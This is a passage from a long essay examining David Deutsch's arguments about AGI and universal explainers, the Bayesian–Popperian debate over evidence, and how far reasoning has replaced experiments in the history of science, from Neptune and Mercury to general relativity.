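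It is harder to settle by argument how far learned experience can guide such a search. One of the sceptics in the LessWrong thread illustrated a hopeless method with a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, having learned from earlier games which moves were worth considering. This showed that a machine can learn to make good guesses in a space too large to search exhaustively, though it doesn't address Deutsch's point about objectives, because Go has a fixed goal. Researchers have tested whether language models have learned to do the same with explanations.

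### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible. His argument for this also leads him to conclude that an AGI could not be smarter than people in any deep sense:

1. A universal computer has a small set of basic operations from which it can build up any computation that any other computer can do, given enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can also simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes. Deutsch says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, using the quantum theory of computation.
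3. A brain is a physical object, so a computer with the right program could do anything a brain does, including think.
4. A brain is itself a universal computer, since a person can follow any program step by step, with pencil and paper if necessary.
5. Thinking is a form of computation. People can therefore think anything an AGI can, except where they run out of speed or memory, and technology can give them more of both.

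The first three steps are the case for AGI. Most computer scientists would accept them, though some philosophers deny that a simulated mind would really think. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps.

In the *David Deutsch* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch discussed an objection that he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, so perhaps extraterrestrials can comprehend something that we never will, because they have special hardware that extra memory could not replace. Deutsch replied by imagining somebody born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could take its place, and the person would then be able to love. He argued that a device could make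 up for our lack of the extraterrestrials' hardware in the same way.

This argument deals with special hardware, but universal hardware may be more common than it suggests. Deutsch told his host, Dwarkesh Patel, that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody rewired its neurons, although he thought doing so would be highly immoral. An ape's brain would then be universal too, yet apes don't understand quantum mechanics, so the difference must lie in the program. A person could also execute every line of an alien's program with pencil and paper without understanding any of the alien's ideas. So the universality of brains doesn't establish that people are universal explainers, Deutsch's term for beings who can create and understand any explanation that anyone could.

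In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues against the idea that some part of the world is permanently beyond human explanation. Such a part would be indistinguishable from magic to us. Claiming that it exists is therefore a bad explanation, because anyone could draw the boundary wherever they liked. He also argues that universality tends to arrive in a jump. For example, a few extra rules turned tallies and limited sets of numerals into systems that can write any number, and there is no further kind of numeral system that can write numbers beyond those.

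The analogy makes his view plausible but falls well short of proof. People have understood some very strange things. But if there were things they could never understand, they would probably not have noticed them, just as apes have not noticed quantum mechanics.

### Does creativity come in degrees?

Patel raised the same question with an animal example. He described a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. He suggested that if cats have a limited form of creativity, people might have a larger but still limited one, and an AGI might have more. Deutsch answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated program that its genes supply. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest must deal with a pattern of trees no wolf has met before, but another wolf in the same place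 would do the same thing. A person sitting by a campfire and telling a scary story about a wolf needs a much less sophisticated program than the wolf does, he said, yet only the person is creating anything.

In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argued that the information for creativity must lie in the relatively small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so the missing idea might be quite compact. But as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, if intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the fourth will look small, yet building it without the other three won't produce something that thinks.

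Patel also said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in one literacy survey couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, in principle. He thought the cause had to be software, meaning their ideas, culture and interests, because a hardware limit would require something like brain damage, which couldn't explain so many cases. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Deutsch suggested that parents may unknowingly respond to some unidentified trait that identical twins share.

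That could be so, but an explanation based on an unnamed trait that affects parents in an unknown way is easy to vary, which is a serious fault by Deutsch's own standard. He proposed it only to show that the correlation doesn't settle the matter. The larger question may not require settling it, because even if every healthy person could understand quantum computing given enough time, one person might need ten weeks and another ten thousand years.

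### What would be left of superintelligence

If Deutsch is right, nobody will build a mind that surpasses ours as far as ours surpasses an insect's. An AGI could improve itself by adding hardware or acquiring better ideas, but people could do both too. In the 2019 essay, he therefore calls it a fallacy to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He notes that people have used tools to help them think since they invented writing and tallying.

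However, the exception for speed and memory is large. In the podcast, Deutsch mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits each of a set of cities and returns home. He said there are cases that people couldn't solve within the age of the universe. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A computer that checks a million routes a second would take about 1,900 years to check them all, while one a million times faster would take 17 hours.

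With 30 cities, though, even the faster computer would need about 140 billion years, ten times the age of the universe. Yet in 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 locations, using methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes without checking them. No plausible increase in speed would have let them do this by checking every route. Their success through better methods supports Deutsch's emphasis on conjecture, but speed still matters, because a faster thinker can look for better ideas faster.

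Patel disputed the claim that people can easily expand their own speed and memory, and his case seems stronger. Physics may allow it, but nobody has done it. An AGI needs only a faster chip, while speeding up a living brain would require surgery, years of animal studies and trials on volunteers, which is the kind of slow experimental work that the earlier argument relied on. If experiments hold anyone back, they will hold back people trying to keep up more than the AGI. Even if people eventually reach the equality Deutsch describes, machines might think much faster for a long time before then.

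Prehistory gives Deutsch another reason to doubt a runaway. He thinks our ancestors were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures used creativity to copy traditions faithfully and suppressed any departure from them. They had the whole physical world to experiment on, yet in a typical generation nobody invented anything. He expects a mind forced to serve a single goal to fail in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence that turns the planet into paper clips. Deutsch thinks such a mind would get stuck on the first problems it hadn't foreseen.

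The evidence for this idea is thin. Prehistoric people left few traces of what they thought, and small, scattered populations might also explain much of the delay. Deutsch concedes that population matters but denies that it was ever the main factor, citing ancient Athens, which achieved far more than larger societies of its time. Even if he is right about tribes that punished novelty, an AI with a fixed final goal could still be free to try any method of reaching it.

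### Quantum gravity and the Erdős conjecture

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

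Deutsch has long held that training alone won't produce a mind that creates knowledge. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman asked him to imagine that in a few years GPT-8, a future OpenAI model, worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model's output would still look like that of a language model, but it could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on them. When Altman asked whether that would be enough, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

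News reports presented this as a new test for AGI, and Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. But Deutsch cares more about the story behind the solution than the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports him saying that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". As in the chess argument, a model that solved quantum gravity because someone had told it to would not have chosen its motivation.

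Quantum gravity was also a revealing example because solving it would mainly show that the model could conjecture. Physicists expect its most distinctive effects at energies around a million billion times higher than today's largest collider can reach, and they have lacked convincing theories at least as much as data. They would still want some way to test the solution.

Language models can also easily produce a fluent account of why they did something, whether or not it is true, and people are not entirely reliable about their own motives either. Deutsch has no exact procedure for telling a true account from a false one. He wrote in 2019 that he shares Turing's supposition that we'll know an AGI when we see one.

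In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Deutsch's published reaction was one word, "Amazing". Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, read it out on a livestream, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Shapira had publicly asked Deutsch whether the result was new knowledge, and complained that Deutsch hadn't answered. The word could express admiration for the mathematics, a change of mind or both. On 30 July, Deutsch led a discussion called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" (LLM stands for large language model) in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme, so he evidently still thought the approach had limits worth discussing.

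The disproof is compatible with Deutsch's claim that present AI doesn't choose its own problems, since Erdős chose this one. It is much harder to reconcile with the stronger view that AI creates no new knowledge at all, which Brett Hall, a writer and podcaster who popularizes Deutsch's ideas, had defended in a debate with Shapira. Mathematicians had tried this problem for decades without finding the answer, so no one could have put it in the program's specification. Someone who still denies that the model made a successful conjecture needs to say what a conjecture requires besides a new idea that survives criticism. If the thinker must also have chosen the problem, then a student who solves a problem set by a supervisor creates no knowledge either.

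Hall has also written a long critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes a similar rejection of such arguments. Its author had considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, until Deutsch's work suggested that the mistake lay in the underlying philosophy of knowledge, prediction and personhood. The author was already persuaded when Hall's critique came. But a forecast like *AI 2027* doesn't depend on machines choosing their own problems. Human researchers could choose the problems and leave the guessing to the machines, and progress might then speed up a great deal without an AGI in Deutsch's sense.

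## The Bayesian objection and Deutsch's reply to it

A machine that took over the guessing would still have to find out which of its guesses were right. How many experiments it would need depends partly on whether evidence can make a theory more probable. Deutsch thinks evidence can only create difficulties for theories. Bayesians think it can do both, and many of the people who expect an intelligence explosion are Bayesians. If they are right, existing scientific measurements may contain far more information than anyone has extracted, and an ideal reasoner could make a lot of progress before it needed new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays introduced many people in AI safety to Bayesian reasoning, once suggested that a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

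### Coins in a bag

Suppose a bag holds ten coins. Two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and six are ordinary. Somebody draws a coin without looking at it and tosses it. Let H be the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, and E the observation that it lands heads. Before the toss, the credence (degree of belief) in H should be 0.2. The probability of E is 0.5, because the two-headed coins contribute 0.2 and the ordinary ones, which land heads half the time, contribute 0.3. If the coin lands heads, Bayes's formula gives the new credence:

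P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

So one toss doubles the credence in H. Five heads in a row would bring it to about 0.91 and ten to 0.997, while a single tail would reduce it to zero.

Deutsch accepts this. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that Bayes's theorem is true and that people get into trouble by ignoring it. For example, someone who discovers that his milkman was born in the same small village as he was, and doesn't ask how many such coincidences were possible, may conclude that the milkman is stalking him. Deutsch objects to what he calls Bayesian epistemology, the idea that knowledge grows when people raise their credence in true theories and lower it in false ones. We know which coins are in the bag and how many there are of each, but nobody has a comparable list of the possible theories of gravity.

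The person with the coin could also turn it over, which would settle the question without any tosses. The formula weights each toss correctly, but somebody has to think of looking at the other side.

### An ideal reasoner that nobody can build

In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to supply the hypotheses and their weights. He represented everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s, and treated every computer program whose output begins with that string as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in binary digits, so a program counts half as much as one that is a digit shorter. To predict the next digit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1. When the digit arrives, the programs that got it wrong are discarded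 and the process repeats.

Solomonoff induction would avoid Deutsch's complaint that updating can't produce new guesses, because it starts with every guess that a program can express. It would also learn quickly. Solomonoff proved that if some program could generate the data, the predictor's squared errors would add up to no more than about 0.35 times the length, in binary digits, of the shortest such program, however long the predictions went on. For a law that fits into 300 binary digits, that limit is equivalent to about a hundred completely wrong predictions.

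Solomonoff's method is uncomputable. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them, so a faster computer would not help. A real machine can only try some of the programs for a limited time, and it has to choose which ones to try, which brings back the guesswork that the ideal reasoner avoided. The weights also depend on the programming language, so two ideal reasoners that started with different languages could disagree for a long time about the same data. Solomonoff's method shows that a modest amount of data could be enough for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't show how close a real reasoner could get to that ideal.

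### Deutsch's case against credences

In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, Deutsch takes Bayesians to believe that science aims to increase our credence in true theories, and that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. These rules make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. So if "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" had 0.9 of whatever science is trying to maximise, its negation would have 0.1. But "the sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing, so it should have none.

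His other argument is that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero. Yet someone who knows both understands a great deal about the world. Physicists also expect to replace both theories one day, so they believe both are false, but their knowledge is in those theories. Deutsch concludes that science seeks explanatory power.

Deutsch gave Carroll a historical example of Popper's point that informative theories are improbable. In Galileo's time, an astronomer who wanted the most probable theory of planetary orbits should have chosen epicycles, in which planets move on circles whose centers move on other circles. An ellipse is one such combination, so the epicycle theory allows every orbit that the ellipse theory allows, and many more. Galileo preferred plain circles, the least probable of the three, because they left less to explain.

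### What Bayesians can say back

Bayesians can answer that "not fusion" stands for many rival explanations, for example that the sun burns chemically or that it shrinks under its own gravity, and that the remaining 0.1 is divided among them. Some of these rivals will be ones nobody has thought of, and a Bayesian has to guess how much credence to set aside for those. Negative results can also be valuable. Michelson and Morley explained nothing when they failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but physicists had good reason to want to know the result.

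In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) worked through a real case in this way. Astronomers had found that the moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction did not match the observations. The prediction relied on the assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation. Dorling guessed that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a credence of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and that only 2 per cent of the credence left for rival theories belonged to ones that would lead anyone to expect such an effect. Updating on the failed prediction then lowers Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. Astronomers did blame the assumption,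 and they were right.

These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. For example, if the theory starts with a probability of 0.6 and the assumption with 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. Newton's theory survives because its rivals do just as badly. This is close to the rule in Deutsch's 2016 paper that an experiment can't refute a theory that has no good rival.

Bayesians can deal with the clash between quantum theory and relativity by restating both as approximations. "General relativity is approximately right about large objects" and "quantum theory is approximately right where gravity is weak" can both be true, and both very probable. Deutsch agreed with Carroll that the two theories are extremely good approximations where physicists want to use them. Some of Deutsch's supporters object that the restatement turns an explanation into a claim about predictions.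 But an approximate statement can still be an explanation. For example, "mass curves spacetime, very nearly as Einstein's equations describe" still describes what exists and what it does. In other cases, a theory may be approximately right only in its predictions. Newton's theory is approximately right about most orbits, yet if Einstein is right, the force that Newton used to explain them doesn't exist.

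A Bayesian's best reply may be to give up the idea that science aims at high credences. Credences could still be useful for deciding what to rely on, and Deutsch's two arguments don't rule this out.

Carroll pressed Deutsch on this using the example of dark matter. Physicists have several plausible explanations of it, including heavy particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter and very light ones called axions, and they have to decide which experiments to fund. Deutsch replied that they should judge the prospects for increasing knowledge. He said nobody can calculate the expected benefit of an experiment, because the best outcome is one that nobody foresaw. That is a fair objection to exact figures, but a judgement about prospects is partly a judgement about what is likely. Deutsch also allowed that physicists could have credences as long as these didn't obey the rules of probability.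 The standard Bayesian reply is that someone whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### The Popper–Miller theorem

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), Popper and the philosopher David Miller accept the Bayesian premise that credences exist and obey the rules of probability, but argue that evidence still gives no inductive support. The proof takes up two pages of *Nature*, and the coin example is enough to follow it.

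They split H into two statements, "H or E" and "H or not-E", which together are equivalent to H. If the coin lands heads, "H or E" is automatically true, and "H or not-E" is true exactly when H is. If it lands tails, the same holds with the two statements swapped.

"H or E" follows from E by logic alone. "H or not-E" amounts to "if the coin lands heads, it has two heads", which is what we would have to add to E to get H. Now define the support that E gives to a statement as the change in its probability, P(statement | E) − P(statement). At least one of the two statements is always true, so P(H) = P(H or E) + P(H or not-E) − 1, both before and after the toss. The constant drops out when we subtract, and the support for H is therefore the sum of the support for the two statements:

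| Statement | Before the toss | After heads | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| H or E | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| H or not-E | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The support for "H or not-E" can never be positive, because it always equals −(1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H | E)). Popper and Miller conclude that E supports only the part of H that E already implies, and counts against everything in H that goes beyond E. If they are right, apparent learning from experience is deduction, partly offset by the negative support for the rest of H.

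Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. Before the toss, most of its 0.7 probability came from the possibility of tails, which would have made it true whether or not H was true. Heads rules out that possibility, so the probability of "H or not-E" falls, whatever we have learned about the coin.

Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that most of what a hypothesis H implies follows only from "H or E" and "H or not-E" together, not from either alone. For example, "the next toss will land heads" follows from H but from neither of those statements, and it goes beyond the first toss. After the first toss lands heads, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, since there is then a 0.4 chance that the coin is two-headed and a 0.6 chance that it is ordinary. Popper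 and Miller conceded such cases, but replied that nobody had produced support without some deductive overlap, and challenged their critics to find a better definition of the content beyond the evidence. The essay regards this reply as a diversion, because the force of the proof depends on the definition it uses.

Eells (1988) disputes the other half of the reading, that the support for "H or E" is purely deductive, in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*. He imagines two people who consider the same hypothesis and evidence but start with different credences. For one of them, "H or E" gains 0.3 and "H or not-E" loses 0.2, so H gains 0.1. For the other, "H or E" gains only 0.1 and "H or not-E" again loses 0.2, so H loses 0.1. The logical relations are the same for both people, so logic alone can't account for the difference between 0.3 and 0.1.

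The theorem holds for every hypothesis and all evidence, including cases like the bag of coins, where Deutsch accepts Bayesian updating. So it can't be the reason updating works for coins but fails for theories of gravity.

He does draw from it the sound warning that evidence can raise a theory's credence without raising the credence of everything the theory implies. Suppose a trial shows that a drug works in adults. This makes "the drug works in adults and children" more probable, even if the trial tells us nothing about children. A researcher who saw only that the general theory had gained credence might skip a trial in children that was still necessary.

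### Evidence that fits both rivals

A simpler result matters more for the speed of research. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, compares the law that all swans are white with the law that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. Call them G₁ and G₂, and let E be the observation of any number of white swans in Austria. Both laws imply E, so P(E | G₁) and P(E | G₂) are both 1, and Bayes's formula gives:

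P(G₁ | E) / P(G₂ | E) = P(G₁) / P(G₂)

Both laws become more probable, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, and observing a million more Austrian swans wouldn't change it. Popper called this result "shattering".

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, repeat Popper's example of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Popper thought the evidence physicists had in 1917 fit both theories equally well. This is historically doubtful, because Einstein had already explained a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not. The logic is still right, and it requires only that the theories make the evidence equally probable, not that they imply it. Martin and colleagues propose a different measure, on which a hypothesis has positive support only if every alternative fits the data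 less well than the best explanation does.

Masrani concludes that probability can't discover laws of nature. A Bayesian would reply that the starting credences already favor some laws over others. The law about violet swans needs an extra clause, so Solomonoff's weights give it much less credence than the simpler law before anyone has seen a swan. Deutsch would reject it because the exception for Austria is arbitrary. Both reasons count against the law without any experiment or count of Austrian swans.

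This limits what an ideal reasoner could learn from existing data. An enormous archive doesn't help anyone choose between two theories that fit all of it equally well. If argument can't decide between them either, even a perfect Bayesian needs a new observation, such as one of a swan outside Austria.

### Shapira against the Increments hosts

In 2024 Liron Shapira, who defends the Bayesian side, debated Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg on Doom Debates. Shapira described his mind as a community of weighted hypotheses that all contribute to every prediction. Chugg objected that engineers design satellites using general relativity, which they know is false in some respects, rather than a weighted average of physical theories. Shapira answered that he would only need to be confident that the satellite would work, and that he gave a probability of less than 1 per cent to some unknown force knocking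 it off course.

Masrani thought this answer would suit an investor. Someone who doesn't yet know how to build a satellite needs both relativity and quantum mechanics, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other. Shapira asked which part of the satellite the contradiction would affect, and the hosts didn't name one. Shapira's answer again relies on the restatement in terms of approximate truth, which works well enough for a finished design, but Masrani was right that having a credence in a design doesn't produce the design.

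They also disagreed about assigning probabilities to future events. Chugg was willing to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, because astronomers have counts and physical models, but not the risk of nuclear war. But they agreed about experiments. Chugg accepted Shapira's point that if engineers didn't know whether time dilation, the relativistic slowing of clocks, would affect a satellite, a Bayesian and a Popperian would both tell them to run tests.

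Bradley gives a reason to expect such agreement. A Bayesian can adopt Popper's rule by rejecting any theory that gives the observed result a probability of zero, and can then say more about the theories that remain. Bradley infers that Bayesians can solve any problem that Popperians can. He adds that they can also adopt Deutsch's ideas about explanation, but he doesn't show how. A Popperian could answer that these further claims about the remaining theories may be false. But if Bradley is right, a Bayesian never needs more tests than a Popperian to reject a theory.

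### Questions that no testing program can settle

Some limits apply to both sides. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, considers a program that receives repeated noisy measurements of one quantity. After each measurement, it must output whether the true average belongs to a particular set of fractions. It may change its answer, but with probability 1 it must make only finitely many mistakes.

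The statistician Thomas Cover had shown in 1973 how to identify the fraction itself. His procedure uses a numbered list of all fractions. As measurements accumulate, it narrows an interval around their average and picks the first fraction on the list that falls inside. If that fraction comes early enough in the list, it is the procedure's answer. Otherwise the answer is that the true average isn't a fraction. The procedure eventually settles on the right answer for every fraction, and for all other numbers except a set so sparse that a number picked at random has no chance of belonging to it.

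Leshem proves that a suitable testing program exists for a set of fractions exactly when a second program, given the fraction itself, could decide whether it belongs to the set while changing its answer only finitely often. If the second program exists, the testing program can use Cover's procedure to find the fraction and the second program to classify it. If the testing program exists, the second program can feed it the same fraction over and over, as if the measurements had no error, and copy its answers. For any other set, no testing program works, however fast it runs or however many measurements it receives.

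The forbidden sets are so peculiar that researchers are unlikely to ask about them. The more important practical problem is that users of the procedure can never tell when it has made its last mistake. Popper would have expected the same of science. The guarantee of being right eventually also doesn't specify how many measurements that will take, so we can't use it to work out how long a fast thinker would have to wait.

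### Where the dispute affects the number of experiments

Whether a successful test raises a theory's probability makes little difference to how long research takes, because the test takes just as long either way. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm at least once, whether or not they agree with Popper and Miller. They could treat fewer people only if somebody understood the drug well enough to predict the harm.

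Deutsch's view can even give less reason to test an explanation than a Bayesian's does. He told Carroll that if physicists had only one good explanation of dark matter, they would behave as if they knew it was true. A Bayesian who gave the same explanation a credence of 0.7 would have a reason to keep checking it, while Deutsch would think it more useful to look for a rival explanation. So whether someone agrees with Deutsch or the Bayesians doesn't determine how many experiments they should expect a fast AI to need.

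The disagreement about where theories come from matters much more. If a machine could come close to Solomonoff's ideal, it would already have the rival explanations that scientists now take years to think of, and it could go straight to the observations that distinguish them. If it has to guess as people do, the number of experiments it needs will depend on how good its guesses are. In either case, it could skip an experiment whenever an old observation already decided between the rival explanations, and we can learn how often that happens only from the history of science.

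## How far thinking has replaced experiments in the history of science

People who expect AI to progress very quickly usually accept that experiments take time, but argue that a much better thinker would need fewer of them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, make this case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster, just as a faster car doesn't shorten the part of a shopping trip spent in the shop. But they list several ways to wait less. Two of these, faster tests and tests run in parallel, also appear in *Think Twice*, the reply to Kelly. The others are:

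- notice that old observations already contain the answer;
- try things out in simulation, as engineers do when they train robots;
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards;
- build faster equipment, such as a bacterium engineered to make a whole series of drugs that a laboratory would otherwise make one by one;
- build something that works whichever theory is true, and skip the test.

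Engineers think more in advance when they can run fewer tests. Programmers can try a change in seconds, so they write software that half works and then repair it. Designers of space probes get one attempt, so they think for years and pack in as many instruments as they can. Even they still rely on tests, and they shake, heat and freeze the hardware on the ground before launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, which they say was clearly correct before anyone tested it on new data. The data already available were about Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had earlier drawn a wrong conclusion from them.

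### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its predicted path by up to about 100 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, reviews the explanations astronomers considered. Some blamed inaccurate old observations, but the newest ones soon disagreed with the predictions too. Others suggested a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet down, or a massive moon, but none of these fitted the records. The two remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

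The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's theory and used it to calculate where the planet now called Neptune had to be. His letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Johann Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found the planet about one degree from the predicted place. As Deutsch would expect, argument and old records had already eliminated most of the rival explanations. The test took one night, and checking that the object moved took another.

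Le Verrier was wrong about much else. He put the planet at an average of 36 times the Earth's distance from the sun, when the actual figure is 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. He had started by assuming that the planet would fit a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, but Neptune does not fit it. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". Krajnović disagrees, because the orbit Le Verrier calculated had to pass close to the real one around that time to account for the motion of Uranus.

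In the same story, old data replaced a long wait. Neptune takes 165 years to go round the sun, so astronomers would have needed decades of new observations to work out its orbit accurately. Sears Cook Walker, at the US Naval Observatory, searched old catalogues instead and found that a French astronomer had recorded Neptune as a star on two nights in 1795. This gave him half a century of motion at once. James Challis in Cambridge had also recorded Neptune twice in August 1846, weeks before Galle saw it, but he missed the planet because he compared the two nights' lists only as far as the 39th star, and Neptune was the 49th.

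Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, moves slowly round the sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier found 38 arcseconds per century left over. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Le Verrier proposed another planet, or a belt of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing the planet, which the press named Vulcan, and more sightings followed, but the planet does not exist.

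Le Verrier had used the same method and theory of gravity to predict both planets, and only a search of the sky could show that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. But the failed searches for Vulcan didn't explain Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, a number he chose to fit that orbit. Mercury's motion remained unexplained for 56 years, mainly because nobody had a better idea.

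### Relativity and the eclipse

In November 1915, Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, without any number adjusted to fit. Yudkowsky and Soares think this should have been enough to accept the theory. In their view, scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight and confirmation bias, and sometimes cheat. Deutsch's theory partly supports them, since an observation can count against a rival explanation whether or not it is new. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 forum post, accuses Yudkowsky's followers of preferring thought experiments to real ones, but its author accepted in the comments that looking up existing data can serve as the experiment.

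They also write that the theory waited eight years for its first test on new data, in 1919, and that the wait held up no real progress. That counts from 1911, when Einstein didn't yet have the full theory. Will (2014) explains in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* that Einstein calculated in 1911 that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.875 arcseconds, and that the finished theory doubled this. Astronomers tried to check the first figure during eclipses, when the moon blocks the sun's glare and nearby stars become visible. Charles Perrine went to Brazil in 1912, but rain kept him from observing the eclipse (*Shadow of the Moon and general relativity*, 2019). Others went to Crimea in 1914, where the First World War and clouds stopped them.

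If either expedition had succeeded, it would have found about twice the bending that Einstein then expected. Einstein corrected the prediction without a measurement of the bending. An intermediate version of his theory, which also predicted the smaller bending, accounted for only 18 arcseconds of Mercury's motion, and this was one of his reasons for abandoning it. Old data therefore partly replaced a new experiment, which is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares than the example they chose.

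In 1919, two British expeditions measured how much the sun bends starlight and got 1.60 and 1.98 arcseconds, close to general relativity's prediction of 1.75. This was good evidence against Newton's theory, but it didn't settle whether general relativity was right. Astronomers at the Lick Observatory in California had found no bending on their plates from 1900 and 1918. General relativity also predicts that light from the sun is slightly redder than the same light produced on Earth, and an observer at Mount Wilson had failed to find this in 1917. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory that gave the right answers for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight but predicted no reddening. Physicists first measured the reddening reliably in 1960, and *Experimental Tests of General Relativity* (2008) dates the definitive measurement of the bending to the late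 1960s.

Will believes that the inconclusive tests partly explain why scientists lost interest in general relativity from the 1920s until the 1960s. If so, the wait for good tests slowed progress but didn't stop it. Theorists still used the theory to describe an expanding universe in the 1920s and the collapse of a star into what we now call a black hole in 1939.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested Einstein's theory in a day by putting a clock on a satellite. The test would be short, but somebody would first have to develop rockets and atomic clocks. Their related example of GPS satellites works better. In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite whose clock had a correction for relativity that they could switch on or off. They left it off for about twenty days and saw the clock gain roughly 38 microseconds a day, within about one per cent of Einstein's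 prediction. Then they switched it on. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria without waiting for the laboratory to identify the one responsible. In both cases, somebody had to think of the true possibility beforehand, and covering several possibilities had to take little extra effort.

### The Higgs boson and supersymmetry

Particle physicists have had to wait much longer for their tests. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other theorists proposed that a field fills all of space and gives mass to some of the particles that carry forces. Higgs pointed out that such a field should have a particle of its own. Physicists detected the particle in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider.

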